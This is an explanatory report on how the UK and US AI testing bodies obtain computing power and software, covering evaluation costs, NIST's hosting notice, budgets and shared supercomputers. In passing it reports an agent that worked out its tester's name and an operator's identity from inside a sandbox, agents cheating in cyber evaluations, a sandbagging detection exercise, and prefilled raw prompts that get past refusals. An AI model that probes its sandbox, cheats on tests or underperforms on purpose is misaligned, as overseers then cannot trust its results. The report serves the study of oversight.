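# How a public AI regulator can obtain advanced computing and software

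## Why an AI regulator needs computing power and software, and how public bodies buy them

Public bodies that oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need their own computing equipment or dependable access to someone else's. Their staff have to run AI models, test them and sometimes keep a copy, which requires the same things AI companies use: specialised chips, current models, and software that connects the two. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most advanced models. People usually call the processing power they supply "compute" and measure it in chips or chip-hours. A company can order more compute in an afternoon, but a public body has to go through procurement, the legally regulated process for choosing a supplier and signing a contract.

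A regulator, in the strict sense, has legal power to demand information or impose penalties. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has such power, but the two best-known government teams that test models do not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of a government department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and had become CAISSI by the end of September 2026. Both are testing bodies that evaluate models, usually by agreement with the makers, and a company has "no obligation to listen to them", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Their own governments don't always listen either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI played a peripheral part in the US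 decision to impose export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, although it had apparently run tests only days before.

### What the work requires

Running evaluations at scale requires chips, model access and software. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists mostly of inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. In the simplest kind, evaluators ask a model a few hundred questions and mark the answers. In newer ones, they give an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see how far it gets.

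In June 2026 AISI published a playbook on the equipment behind such tests, which it had spent two years building. The equipment has five layers: a framework for writing and scoring tests, sealed environments in which agents can run untrusted code, a controlled connection to the model providers that records calls and limits spending, a platform for the researchers, and supercomputer-scale inference for the largest models. The first three are software, and much of it is free. AISI released its test framework, Inspect, in 2024, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. The sealed environments are harder to get right. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent into one, and despite the precautions the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator.

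How much a regulator spends on chips depends on how long its test tasks are. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and every token takes computation. For AISI's July 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, researchers ran the same tests with larger and larger token budgets. Models completed about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do hacking work that takes a person about 2 hours; with 50 million, they could reliably do work that takes 14 hours. A testing body short of compute therefore underestimates what models can do, most of all on the long, hard tasks that worry governments most. This does not hold for every test. On HealthBench, a medical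 test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

The cost of testing AI models is still small by government standards. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large academic exercise at about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 a run, though testing one leading model on a single demanding test set can cost $2,829. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of any given level of performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold annually. A regulator therefore has reason to pay for testing early, because capabilities that only a well-funded tester can get out of a model this year may be cheap for ordinary users next year.

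The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the full cost of CAISI's assigned work at $84 million a year. It set compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million, which ties compute spending to the number of employees. AISI's results suggest that compute spending depends instead on the length of the tasks, so IFP's compute estimate may well be too low.

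Hosting a model is mainly a matter of chips, with some software to run them. To host a model is to hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download these, so access is free and the hardware is not. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone occupy thirteen of them before the model has answered a single question. (A closed model's weights would also need a building secure against theft.)

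A regulator needs computing power to find out what happens when somebody changes a model. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose safeguard was the removal of dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked, but it could not be relied on to survive further training. A tester who can only send questions to a model cannot discover this weakness.

To check a company's claims, a tester needs access to the model first, then software. The model usually runs on the company's chips, because outsiders reach most closed models through an API, an interface for sending questions to a model on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore limit how quickly they test. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often share one API connection with a cap on usage, and some now get days where they used to get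 weeks. If such a tester reports a lower score than the developer did, it may be because the tester used up its allowance of tokens.

A regulator can do some of the work of tracking progress without chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI development, calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, which require a law and a database. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks, the standard test sets, often miss important capabilities. The rest of the tracking requires running the same tests on each new model under the same conditions, as AISI has done since November 2023 in the work behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and that again needs all three inputs. The measured speed of progress also depends on how many tokens a model can use per task. With 2.5 million tokens, AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks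 models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. For models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million.

Someone also has to read the test results. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI team described reviewing 6,390 records of agents at work. Such records often run to dozens of pages each. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that they can show why an agent failed, for example because it refused the task or a tool broke, while a score shows only how often it failed. They can also show that an agent succeeded by cheating, which AISI found in every one of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. There is too much for staff to read, so the testing bodies have AI models do a first pass. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports work with AISI on shared methods for this. The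 task requires software and a model to read the records. A body that would rather not send confidential test records to an AI company also needs chips, because it must run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### The case for public equipment

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on how to design institutions for AI governance, argues that a government should own or control some compute, data and test facilities rather than rely entirely on companies and universities to test AI and report back. Officials who write rules for a technology need to know what it can do. An institution with these resources can find out for itself, or at least check what others tell it. Otherwise it has to ask outsiders, who may become its only source on what is possible and can then shape the rules, perhaps in their own interest.

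Stix concedes that fully levelling power may be neither necessary nor desirable, and is not asking government institutions to become technology companies. Stix also notes that equipment is no use without people who understand it. The paper gives no example of a regulator without equipment being misled, so the argument rests on reasoning alone, and its weakest part is the claim that the developer is the "only source". Academics, rival firms and private evaluators can all contradict the developer of a model on public sale. They usually cannot do so for an unreleased model, but a government's own chips do not help much there either, because the developer still decides who gets access. Legal powers matter more in that case, since, as Stix writes elsewhere in the paper, an investigator's findings differ greatly depending on whether it relies on the goodwill of those it investigates or has the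 legal right to demand their internal records.

A month earlier, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had made a more practical case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Both papers start from the worry that governments cannot keep pace with the technology. Whittlestone and Clark asked governments to measure AI systems (gather information that reduces uncertainty about them) and monitor them by repeating the measurements over time. Outside contractors could do part of the work, but the government should set the aims and keep control of the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. It would then get results that fit its decisions, train its own experts, and depend less on third parties. Their model was a 2019 NIST study that tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

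Clark, one of the two authors, worked at Anthropic, which is part of the industry that the scheme would measure. It may be more telling that the scheme would require little of that industry. Governments would test products already on the market, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. That level of access was reasonable for testing facial recognition in 2021, but it is not enough for a body that wants to examine a model before release.

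Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without such a programme, the information gap would widen, deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried lawmaking would follow. Some of this has happened. IFP describes how, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the White House hastily assembled a task force and the Treasury summoned bank chiefs, while the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. IFP uses this episode to argue for a bigger CAISI budget. But the US already had a measurement body by then, so the episode better fits another of Whittlestone and Clark's warnings, that a government might set up such a body and fail to connect it to the people who make decisions.

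*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes further than either paper. It treats evaluation equipment as a public good, like the system of weights and measures, and argues that the law should protect this equipment from the interests of the companies being tested.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) looked for ways to reduce these costs, out of concern that many more companies might soon build leading models, too many for a body like AISI to cover. Automated evaluations, if they were good enough, would limit the cost because a regulator could run them on each new system with little staff time. The regulator could even offer them free, along with a safety accreditation that companies could show to customers and insurers.

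The proviso is hard to meet, given how often models cheat on tests. Automation also shifts spending from salaries to tokens. That is worthwhile in IFP's budget, where staff and overheads make up about 85% of the total, but it makes a regulator more dependent on compute. AISI has since released a tool, optstop, that saves some of the cost by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

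### Buying, renting, borrowing and building

A public body can get computing power and software in four ways. It can buy machines, which also means finding a building, electricity and engineers. It can rent, paying a cloud company by the chip-hour or a model provider by the token. It can borrow, by using another ministry's supercomputer or accepting free access from an AI company. Borrowing is cheap and quick, but the owner decides whose work runs first. Or it can build, as AISI did with its Inspect software. Building hardware takes longer. In a fast project, the British supercomputer Isambard-AI went from no data centre and no operating team in late 2023 to launch in less than two years, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

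Whether a regulator should buy or rent chips depends largely on how steadily it would use them. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 to buy and another $30,000 to house and power over its life, while a cloud company rents out the same chip for $3 an hour. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months of continuous use. A regulator that tests in bursts around model releases, and uses the chip a quarter of the time, would take about nine years to reach that point, which is longer than the chip's useful life.

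### How an ordinary purchase runs

Procurement law differs between countries, but the sequence is much the same. Take a testing body that wants two years of GPU capacity.

A public body begins a purchase by writing down what the equipment must do, and a finance officer confirms that the money exists. It is good practice to describe a function (so many tokens an hour from a model of a given size) instead of a brand, because naming one maker's chip almost decides who wins the contract. Staff then research the market by asking suppliers what is on sale and at what price, and look for spare capacity elsewhere in government. This helps prevent waste, but it also gives suppliers an early chance to influence the specification.

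The body then publishes an invitation to bid, with the requirement, the deadline and the scoring rules, so that every supplier sees the same information at the same time. A panel scores the bids when they arrive. Suppose quality counts for 60 points and price for 40, with the cheapest bid getting full marks for price and the others a proportionate share. Firm A bids $10 million and earns 70% for quality, while firm B bids $8 million and earns 60%. A gets 42 points for quality and 32 for price, a total of 74. B gets 36 and 40, a total of 76, and wins. With weights of 70 and 30, A would have won by 73 to 72. An official who could set the weights after opening the bids could pick the winner, so the rules require the body to announce its criteria beforehand.

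The buyer then chooses a winner, but usually has to wait before going ahead with the contract. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, most buyers must wait at least eight working days between announcing the winner and signing, so that losing bidders can object. In the United States, a loser can protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which has 100 days to rule, and the buyer must normally put the contract on hold until it does. Publicity and the right of challenge are meant to prevent favouritism, while market research and competition on price are meant to prevent waste.

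Security approval is meant to protect secrets. Specialists examine the system, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Much of this can happen only once the equipment is in place, so a public body may own or rent machines for months before it can put sensitive material on them. Using cloud services that already have government approval shortens the wait.

Several instruments let public bodies skip or reorder these steps. A framework contract fixes terms in advance so that a public body can place individual orders without a new competition. Other transaction agreements are US government agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules and are not ordinary procurement contracts. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets set criteria. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory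 that an outside organisation runs for one US agency under a long-term agreement, so the agency does not need a new competition for each piece of work.

Public bodies tend to meet the same obstacles whichever route they take. Legislatures approve money one year at a time, and the amount may not follow the cost of testing. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported. A six-month competition followed by a bid protest may not finish until the model that prompted it is out of date. Chips improve so quickly that a new machine may be a generation behind when it opens. Security accreditation can delay the use of equipment that the body is already paying for. People who can run these systems are scarce, which Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blamed on pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits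 sell their investments. Software written for one supplier's chips or cloud is expensive to move, so the body can become dependent on that supplier, a problem known as vendor lock-in. The companies under examination also often control the models and access to them. Lawrence Chan, a former evaluator, told Axios of private testers that "you have to stay on their good side."

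## The US testing centre: renting computing from commercial hosts

CAISI, the US testing body, can download open-weight models like anyone else, but it needs somewhere to run them. It began its public search for a commercial host on 24 February 2026 with NIST's notice *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), numbered NIST-CAISI-26-SS01. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, had tasked CAISI with evaluating leading models, including open-weight ones, for national security risks. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI can hardly count on their makers for the early access that some American companies have agreed to give it.

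The notice was only market research. Companies could describe what they offered in up to twelve pages, and NIST promised them neither payment nor a contract. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) had taken the same approach five months earlier to look for companies to produce and label test data.

### The original seven requirements

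NIST wanted a host that could support a new model within the first few business days of its release. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is out, so a warning two months later is of little use. The deadline is hard to meet because new models often have a new internal design, and engineers have to adapt the software that runs them before they work.

The host also had to run each model accurately. Two companies can run the same weights and get different scores. One may round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips, which can reduce accuracy. Another may use software that misreads the format in which the model asks for a tool, making a model that can run programs seem unable to. NIST singled out reasoning and tool use, and required a checklist to confirm that the host served models correctly. Such errors nearly always look like weaknesses in the model,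 so a testing body that missed one would probably report the model as safer than it is.

The third requirement was for capacity that grows quickly on demand, without CAISI having to reserve all of it in advance. Testing comes in bursts. Attempting a hundred hacking tasks ten times each, with the larger of AISI's token budgets (50 million tokens per attempt), would take 50 billion tokens. To finish in a week, the host would have to process about 83,000 tokens a second, and the following week CAISI might need almost nothing. Under NIST's terms, the host would bear the cost of the quiet weeks or spread it over other customers whose busy weeks fall at different times.

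CAISI has to compare each new model with older ones under the same conditions, so NIST asked for many models by default and the ability to add others quickly. Keeping an old model ready costs money even when nobody uses it, because its weights take up memory on the chips.

The host could not retain any inference data, meaning the questions CAISI sends and the answers it receives. Some of those questions would concern weapons or software flaws. Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak, because a developer can train its next model on them, and that model's score then measures memory. The last two requirements were high uptime, since an interruption can ruin an agent's task after hours of work, and prices in line with the industry's usual rates.

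The companies' replies would also help NIST decide whether to reserve the competition for small businesses, Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. In this industry, a small business has up to $40 million in annual revenue. Few companies of that size are likely to own enough chips to handle 83,000 tokens a second, though a small reseller could bid and pass the work to a larger host.

### What NIST added in March

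On 10 March, the day replies were due, NIST published a revised notice and gave companies until 16 March to respond. The revision made explicit that the host must handle large volumes of tokens and many simultaneous requests, and it added three requirements.

The first was raw prompting, which means sending text to a model without the usual chat template. Chat software normally wraps a user's words in this template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Without it, a tester can write the first few words of the model's answer in a compliant tone and see whether the model continues where it would otherwise refuse. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can do this, so a tester who used only an ordinary chat service would miss one of the easiest attacks. NIST also wanted this access unfiltered, because if a host blocked dangerous questions, CAISI would be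 measuring the host's filter rather than the model.

NIST also asked for direct access to GPUs. The host could offer this as "bare metal", a whole machine without the host's software layer, or as "passthrough", a virtual machine with direct control of the chips. Either way, CAISI could run any program it liked. It could train a model further to see whether this removes its safeguards, as it can with the protein models that AISI studied, or record what happens inside a model as it runs. Neither is possible through a service that sells a model's answers by the token.

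That line changed the purchase considerably, because selling tokens and renting out machines are different businesses. Token sellers make money by running many customers' requests on the same chips, while rental companies give each machine to one customer at a time. Many companies do both, but those that offer new models soonest don't necessarily have spare machines to rent, so a single contract for both jobs reduces the number of suitable suppliers.

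The last addition was a set of security requirements. The host had to apply NIST's own standard for protecting "controlled unclassified information", meaning non-secret material that the government restricts, to every part of the system that handles it. It had to use government-validated encryption software and a login method that prevents fake websites from stealing users' login details. All machines, storage and processing had to be in the United States. This keeps the data under US law and away from foreign staff and data centres, but it also stops a host from sending overflow work to idle chips in Europe or Asia.

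NIST then named three certifications that it preferred but did not require. FedRAMP is the federal programme that approves cloud services for use across government. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is a private auditor's finding on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. CMMC Level 2 is the Defense Department's certificate for contractors that handle controlled information.

### Speed against certification

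A certificate covers a system as it was when assessed, but a host that adds new models within days of their release keeps changing its system. The government validates specific versions of encryption modules, for example, so a company that updates a module may have to wait for a new validation. A cloud service with FedRAMP approval may need another review before a major change. Large cloud companies can afford these reviews and tend to have the certificates, but they have less reason to offer every new Chinese model quickly. Smaller hosts compete to offer new models first, and many have never sold to the government.

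New models also pose a security problem, because some come with their own program code, which the host has to run to use the model. A careful security team would want more than a few business days to inspect that code first. The requirement for ordinary prices is also hard to meet, because cloud companies commonly charge more for their government services to recover the cost of such work.

As a compromise, NIST required the controls but made the certificates optional. A fast host without certificates could still win if it had the controls. But someone then has to check that it does, and certificates exist largely so that agencies don't have to check for themselves.

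CAISI could avoid much of the conflict by splitting the work by sensitivity. Most tests of general ability contain nothing sensitive, and a fast commercial host could run those in the first week. Questions about weapons could wait for a certified host or for the government's own machines. The notice allows this because NIST applied the security standard only to the parts of the system that handle controlled information. It still requires all infrastructure to be in the United States.

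### Whether a contract followed

NIST planned to ask for quotations in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 March, and to award a contract by the end of the third, on 30 June. It kept this schedule when it added the new requirements, which left fifteen days between the revised deadline for replies and the end of the second quarter. Four months from first notice to contract would have been quick for a federal purchase of this kind.

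It is unclear whether NIST met the timetable. No request for quotations or award under the notice's number appears to be public. A contract may still exist, because NIST had asked companies which framework contracts they already held, and an order under one of those could have a different number.

NIST did buy hardware that summer. HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts, lists an order of 25 August for four Nvidia HGX B300 servers at $2,189,867. NIST placed the order through a framework contract run by NASA, received nine bids in a competition limited to small businesses, and set an end date of 29 October. The record does not name CAISI, so the servers may be for another part of NIST, but the order still shows the price of buying instead of renting. An HGX B300 normally has eight GPUs, which would put the price at about $68,000 per GPU. Together, the eight GPUs have about two terabytes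 of memory, enough for one server to hold the trillion-weight model that would fill thirteen H100s.

The server order was probably easier to place than a hosting contract would have been. Servers are a standard product that many resellers can supply, and the buyer doesn't have to inspect anyone's data centre. The buyer also pays only once, which suits an agency funded a year at a time. However, NIST's own staff then have to secure the machines and keep them running.

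### How much money the centre has

IFP put the centre's funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated about $10 million of that for the year. The rest came from a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for updating agencies' computer systems. The loan was for $10 million, split evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026. It predated the AI Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, but IFP counted it because the work overlapped. By IFP's account, the loan money ran out on 30 September 2026, and the centre began the next fiscal year with a third less funding unless other money replaced it.

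Other reports gave a much larger figure for the same year. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*, divided the $55 million into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other AI research. The confusion comes from the statement that accompanied the spending law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole and "up to" $10 million to work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less and still followed the instruction.

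The president signed that law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By then the fiscal year was almost four months old, and the hosting notice came out a month later. The late budget may explain part of the hurry in NIST's timetable, since the agency had eight months left to commit the money.

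The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, made up of the existing $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of leading models, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The total is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a limited centre would need to run basic evaluations while dropping many of its secondary tasks. The administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and IFP considers it too low given developments since then. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an April letter from members of the House, supports funding for NIST and the centre and stresses NIST's century of experience in setting technical standards.

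Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 funding by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the committee's spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending. It expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The latest full-year appropriation is therefore still the one for 2026, with its limit of $10 million.

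IFP also lists ways to fund the centre without a new appropriation. NIST's leaders could move money from its laboratories, whose main account is about $1.1 billion and roughly 70% flexible. Other agencies could pay the centre for evaluations. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. This fund would suit buying servers better than a hosting contract, because rent must be paid every year. A public body can therefore end up with machines it uses too little to justify owning, because money for buying was easier to get than money for renting.

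### From a budget to GPU-hours

IFP based its estimate on staffing. It spoke to members of evaluation organisations, estimated how many staff each of the centre's tasks would need, and budgeted about $350,000 a year per person for most roles, including benefits and other employment costs. The four main areas of work come to $52 million, including $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. IFP then added support staff and a 10% allowance for overheads. Contracts with outside experts add another 10% of the resulting base, in addition to the 8% for compute.

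A total budget of $84 million leaves $5.7 million for computing. The total is a base budget plus 10% of the base for outside contracts and 8% for computing, so the base is $71.2 million and outside contracts get $7.1 million. At $350,000 a person, the base would pay for about 185 people, or around $31,000 of computing per person each year.

GPU prices vary with the chip, the length of the commitment and the supplier. At $3 an hour, the round figure used in the earlier comparison of buying and renting, $5.7 million pays for 1.9 million GPU-hours, or 217 GPUs running continuously for a year. The table applies the same 8% to smaller budgets. IFP did not publish such a breakdown for the current budget, and a small centre might well divide its money differently.

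| Annual budget | Compute share | GPU-hours at $3 | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | $0.68 million | 226,000 | 26 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | $1.0 million | 339,000 | 39 |
| $26 million (IFP's limited centre) | $1.8 million | 588,000 | 67 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped centre) | $5.7 million | 1,900,000 | 217 |

If the price were $6 an hour, every figure in the last two columns would halve. NIST's server order provides a rough check. A $68,000 GPU that runs continuously for four years costs about $1.95 an hour before electricity, space and staff, or $7.80 if it runs a quarter of the time. The four servers would have used up more than three years of the compute budget in the table's first row.

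Even the smaller budgets look comfortable next to the published price of a single evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a test of one leading model that cost $2,829, the price of about 940 GPU-hours. An equipped centre could afford 2,000 such tests a year, and a centre on $10 million could afford 240.

Renting is harder to afford when the tests involve long tasks. Suppose a host charges $1 per million tokens for an open-weight model, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. The set of hacking tests described above uses 50 billion tokens, so it would cost $50,000. To examine 20 models a year in six areas of risk at that depth, the centre would need 120 such sets. These would cost $6 million, slightly more than IFP's whole compute budget for an equipped centre. On $10 million a year, the centre could afford 13 sets, enough for about two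 models. With AISI's lower limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, each set would cost $2,500 and cost would hardly restrict testing, but the centre would miss much of what the models can do.

The $1 price is the least reliable number in this calculation. Leading closed models can cost several times as much, unless their makers provide free access. Spending could also be lower, because an agent that succeeds early does not use its full allowance, hosts often discount text that a model has already processed, and prices fall fast. According to IFP, spending could be higher because testers have to try many different set-ups around a model to find its best performance, and each attempt uses more tokens.

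Writing tests can cost far more than running them. In September 2025 NIST agreed to pay Analygence up to $2,095,338 for a year's work on tasks that measure the hacking abilities of leading models (HigherGov, 2025). Analygence was to supply the equivalent of about 13 full-time workers. The same money would pay for about 42 of the $50,000 test runs. It would also use up nearly all of the roughly $2.2 million a year that IFP's limited centre would have for outside contracts. IFP's expectation that tests will last many years before they need major changes seems optimistic for hacking, given how fast AISI found models improving.

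### Legal footing and leadership

No law establishes the centre. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused its mandate on national security and foreign competition. A future secretary could change the mandate again or close the centre. The AI Action Plan gives it little protection because, as IFP points out, the plan only recommends tasks to agencies.

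Members of Congress have tried to fix this. Two days after the first hosting notice, senators introduced a bill to authorise the centre, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved another bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

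Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill. Roll Call also reported that Obernolte was drafting a wider bill with Representative Lori Trahan that would give the centre legal status and override many state AI laws. The wider bill could give the centre that status sooner, or make it depend on the outcome of a much more divisive debate.

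The centre's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In April the government hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

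The centre is an awkward customer for a hosting company. NIST wants the host to have chips ready at short notice without a reservation, and to meet security rules that take months of work. The client's compute budget may be under $1 million, and the law that funds it is days from expiry. A large cloud company can take that risk because it already has the chips and many of the certificates. A small specialist would have to invest first, and might reasonably decline. On-demand rental suits the centre because it can stop paying whenever its money runs out, but for the same reason it may not attract the best hosts.

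The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August, ABC News reported. The published results had been the best public evidence of which models the centre could run and how soon after their release, so outsiders can no longer judge from its work how well it is equipped.

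## The UK AI Security Institute: a reserved share of national supercomputers

The UK government gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) a share of supercomputers it was buying anyway. The government pays for a large machine, a university runs it for researchers across the country, and AISI gets part of its time. Because AISI tests in bursts, owning chips would be expensive, as they would sit idle between tests. Sharing reduces this waste because other people can use the chips when AISI doesn't need them. AISI also doesn't have to run the purchase, find a building or hire the engineers. However, it has to fit its work to a machine designed mainly for scientists.

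### From a taskforce to two supercomputers

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to evaluate the most advanced models. AISI recalled a year later that the science department had one AI researcher when the taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The prime minister's data science team was helping it get its first chips, which it wanted for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and for studying how models work inside.

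A much larger supply of computing power was already on the way. That spring a review called *The Future of Compute* had found that Britain lacked supercomputers suited to AI, and had recommended a national AI Research Resource (AIRR). In July, according to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the government asked supercomputer centres whether any could house a big AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs, in a car park with five megawatts of power where it was already installing another computer. The government announced the award on 13 September and asked for as many GPUs as the power supply allowed. By mid-October the university had chosen HPE as the manufacturer, which fitted 5,448 Nvidia GPUs within that limit.

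The hardware and prefabricated data centre for this machine, Isambard-AI, cost over £200 million. Electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years. If every chip ran all the time, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year at £1.05 to £1.26 each. No machine runs at full capacity all the time, but even at three-quarters use, a GPU-hour would cost under £1.70, well below the $3 commercial rate assumed in the earlier comparisons.

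The second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips and came from Dell and StackHPC, a small British company. Both machines were late. In November 2023 the UK government expected Dawn to be running within two months, and the Bristol team planned to have all of Isambard-AI in production by the end of 2024. In July 2024 Dawn offered about 400 chips to early users and Isambard-AI was still under construction, according to a minister's answer to Parliament carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AIRR opened in July 2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, ordinary users got access to the full Isambard-AI in August, 22 months after the university chose HPE.

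The university says machines of this size usually take three to five years to complete. AISI did not have to wait for the whole machine, because the first 168 GPUs arrived in March 2024 and AISI took part in the earliest pilots. But a testing body that relied only on this route would have had very little compute for its first two years.

Each machine had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at launch. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promises over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. There are signs that this expansion has begun. The government added the chipmaker AMD to its list of partners in August 2026, according to its *AI Research Resource* (2026), and the research funder UKRI now invites applications for time on Isambard-AI or on a service called Zenith.

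### How large a share AISI has

When the UK government launched AISI in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to AIRR (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Priority access gets a user computing time sooner, but someone else still decides how that time is allocated. The July 2025 roadmap went further by guaranteeing AISI a dedicated track and letting it decide how to divide up its own capacity.

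Other users have to compete for computing time. Under the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), scientists had a month to apply for between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours per project, and their proposals went to an independent panel. That process is too slow for a body that wants to test a model in the week of its release.

The guarantee also matters because demand far exceeds supply. The other dedicated track belongs to the Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports requests for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The fund doubled its start-ups' compute in response. Without a reserved share, AISI would compete with those companies for the same chips, and ministers might favour the companies because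 they want British start-ups to grow.

The size of AISI's share does not appear to be public. AISI tells job applicants that it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute, but that is the value of the machines, not of AISI's share. Even a small share would be large by American standards, since 4% of Isambard-AI would match the 217 or so GPUs that IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI would pay to run all year.

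A reserved share brings back some of the waste that sharing avoids. If AISI reserves 200 chips for the weeks when new models appear, they sit idle the rest of the time unless AISI lends them out or has other work to run. It seems to have plenty of other work, since the draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* describes AISI's use as ranging from daily interactive coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs.

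### What the machine is good for

Isambard-AI suits research on models whose weights AISI holds. One of AISI's talks at the summit described a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team hid sandbagging and the other tried ten methods of detecting it. None of the methods was reliable, and the more effective ones needed deeper access to the model than outside evaluators often get. AISI can have that access at any time if it runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

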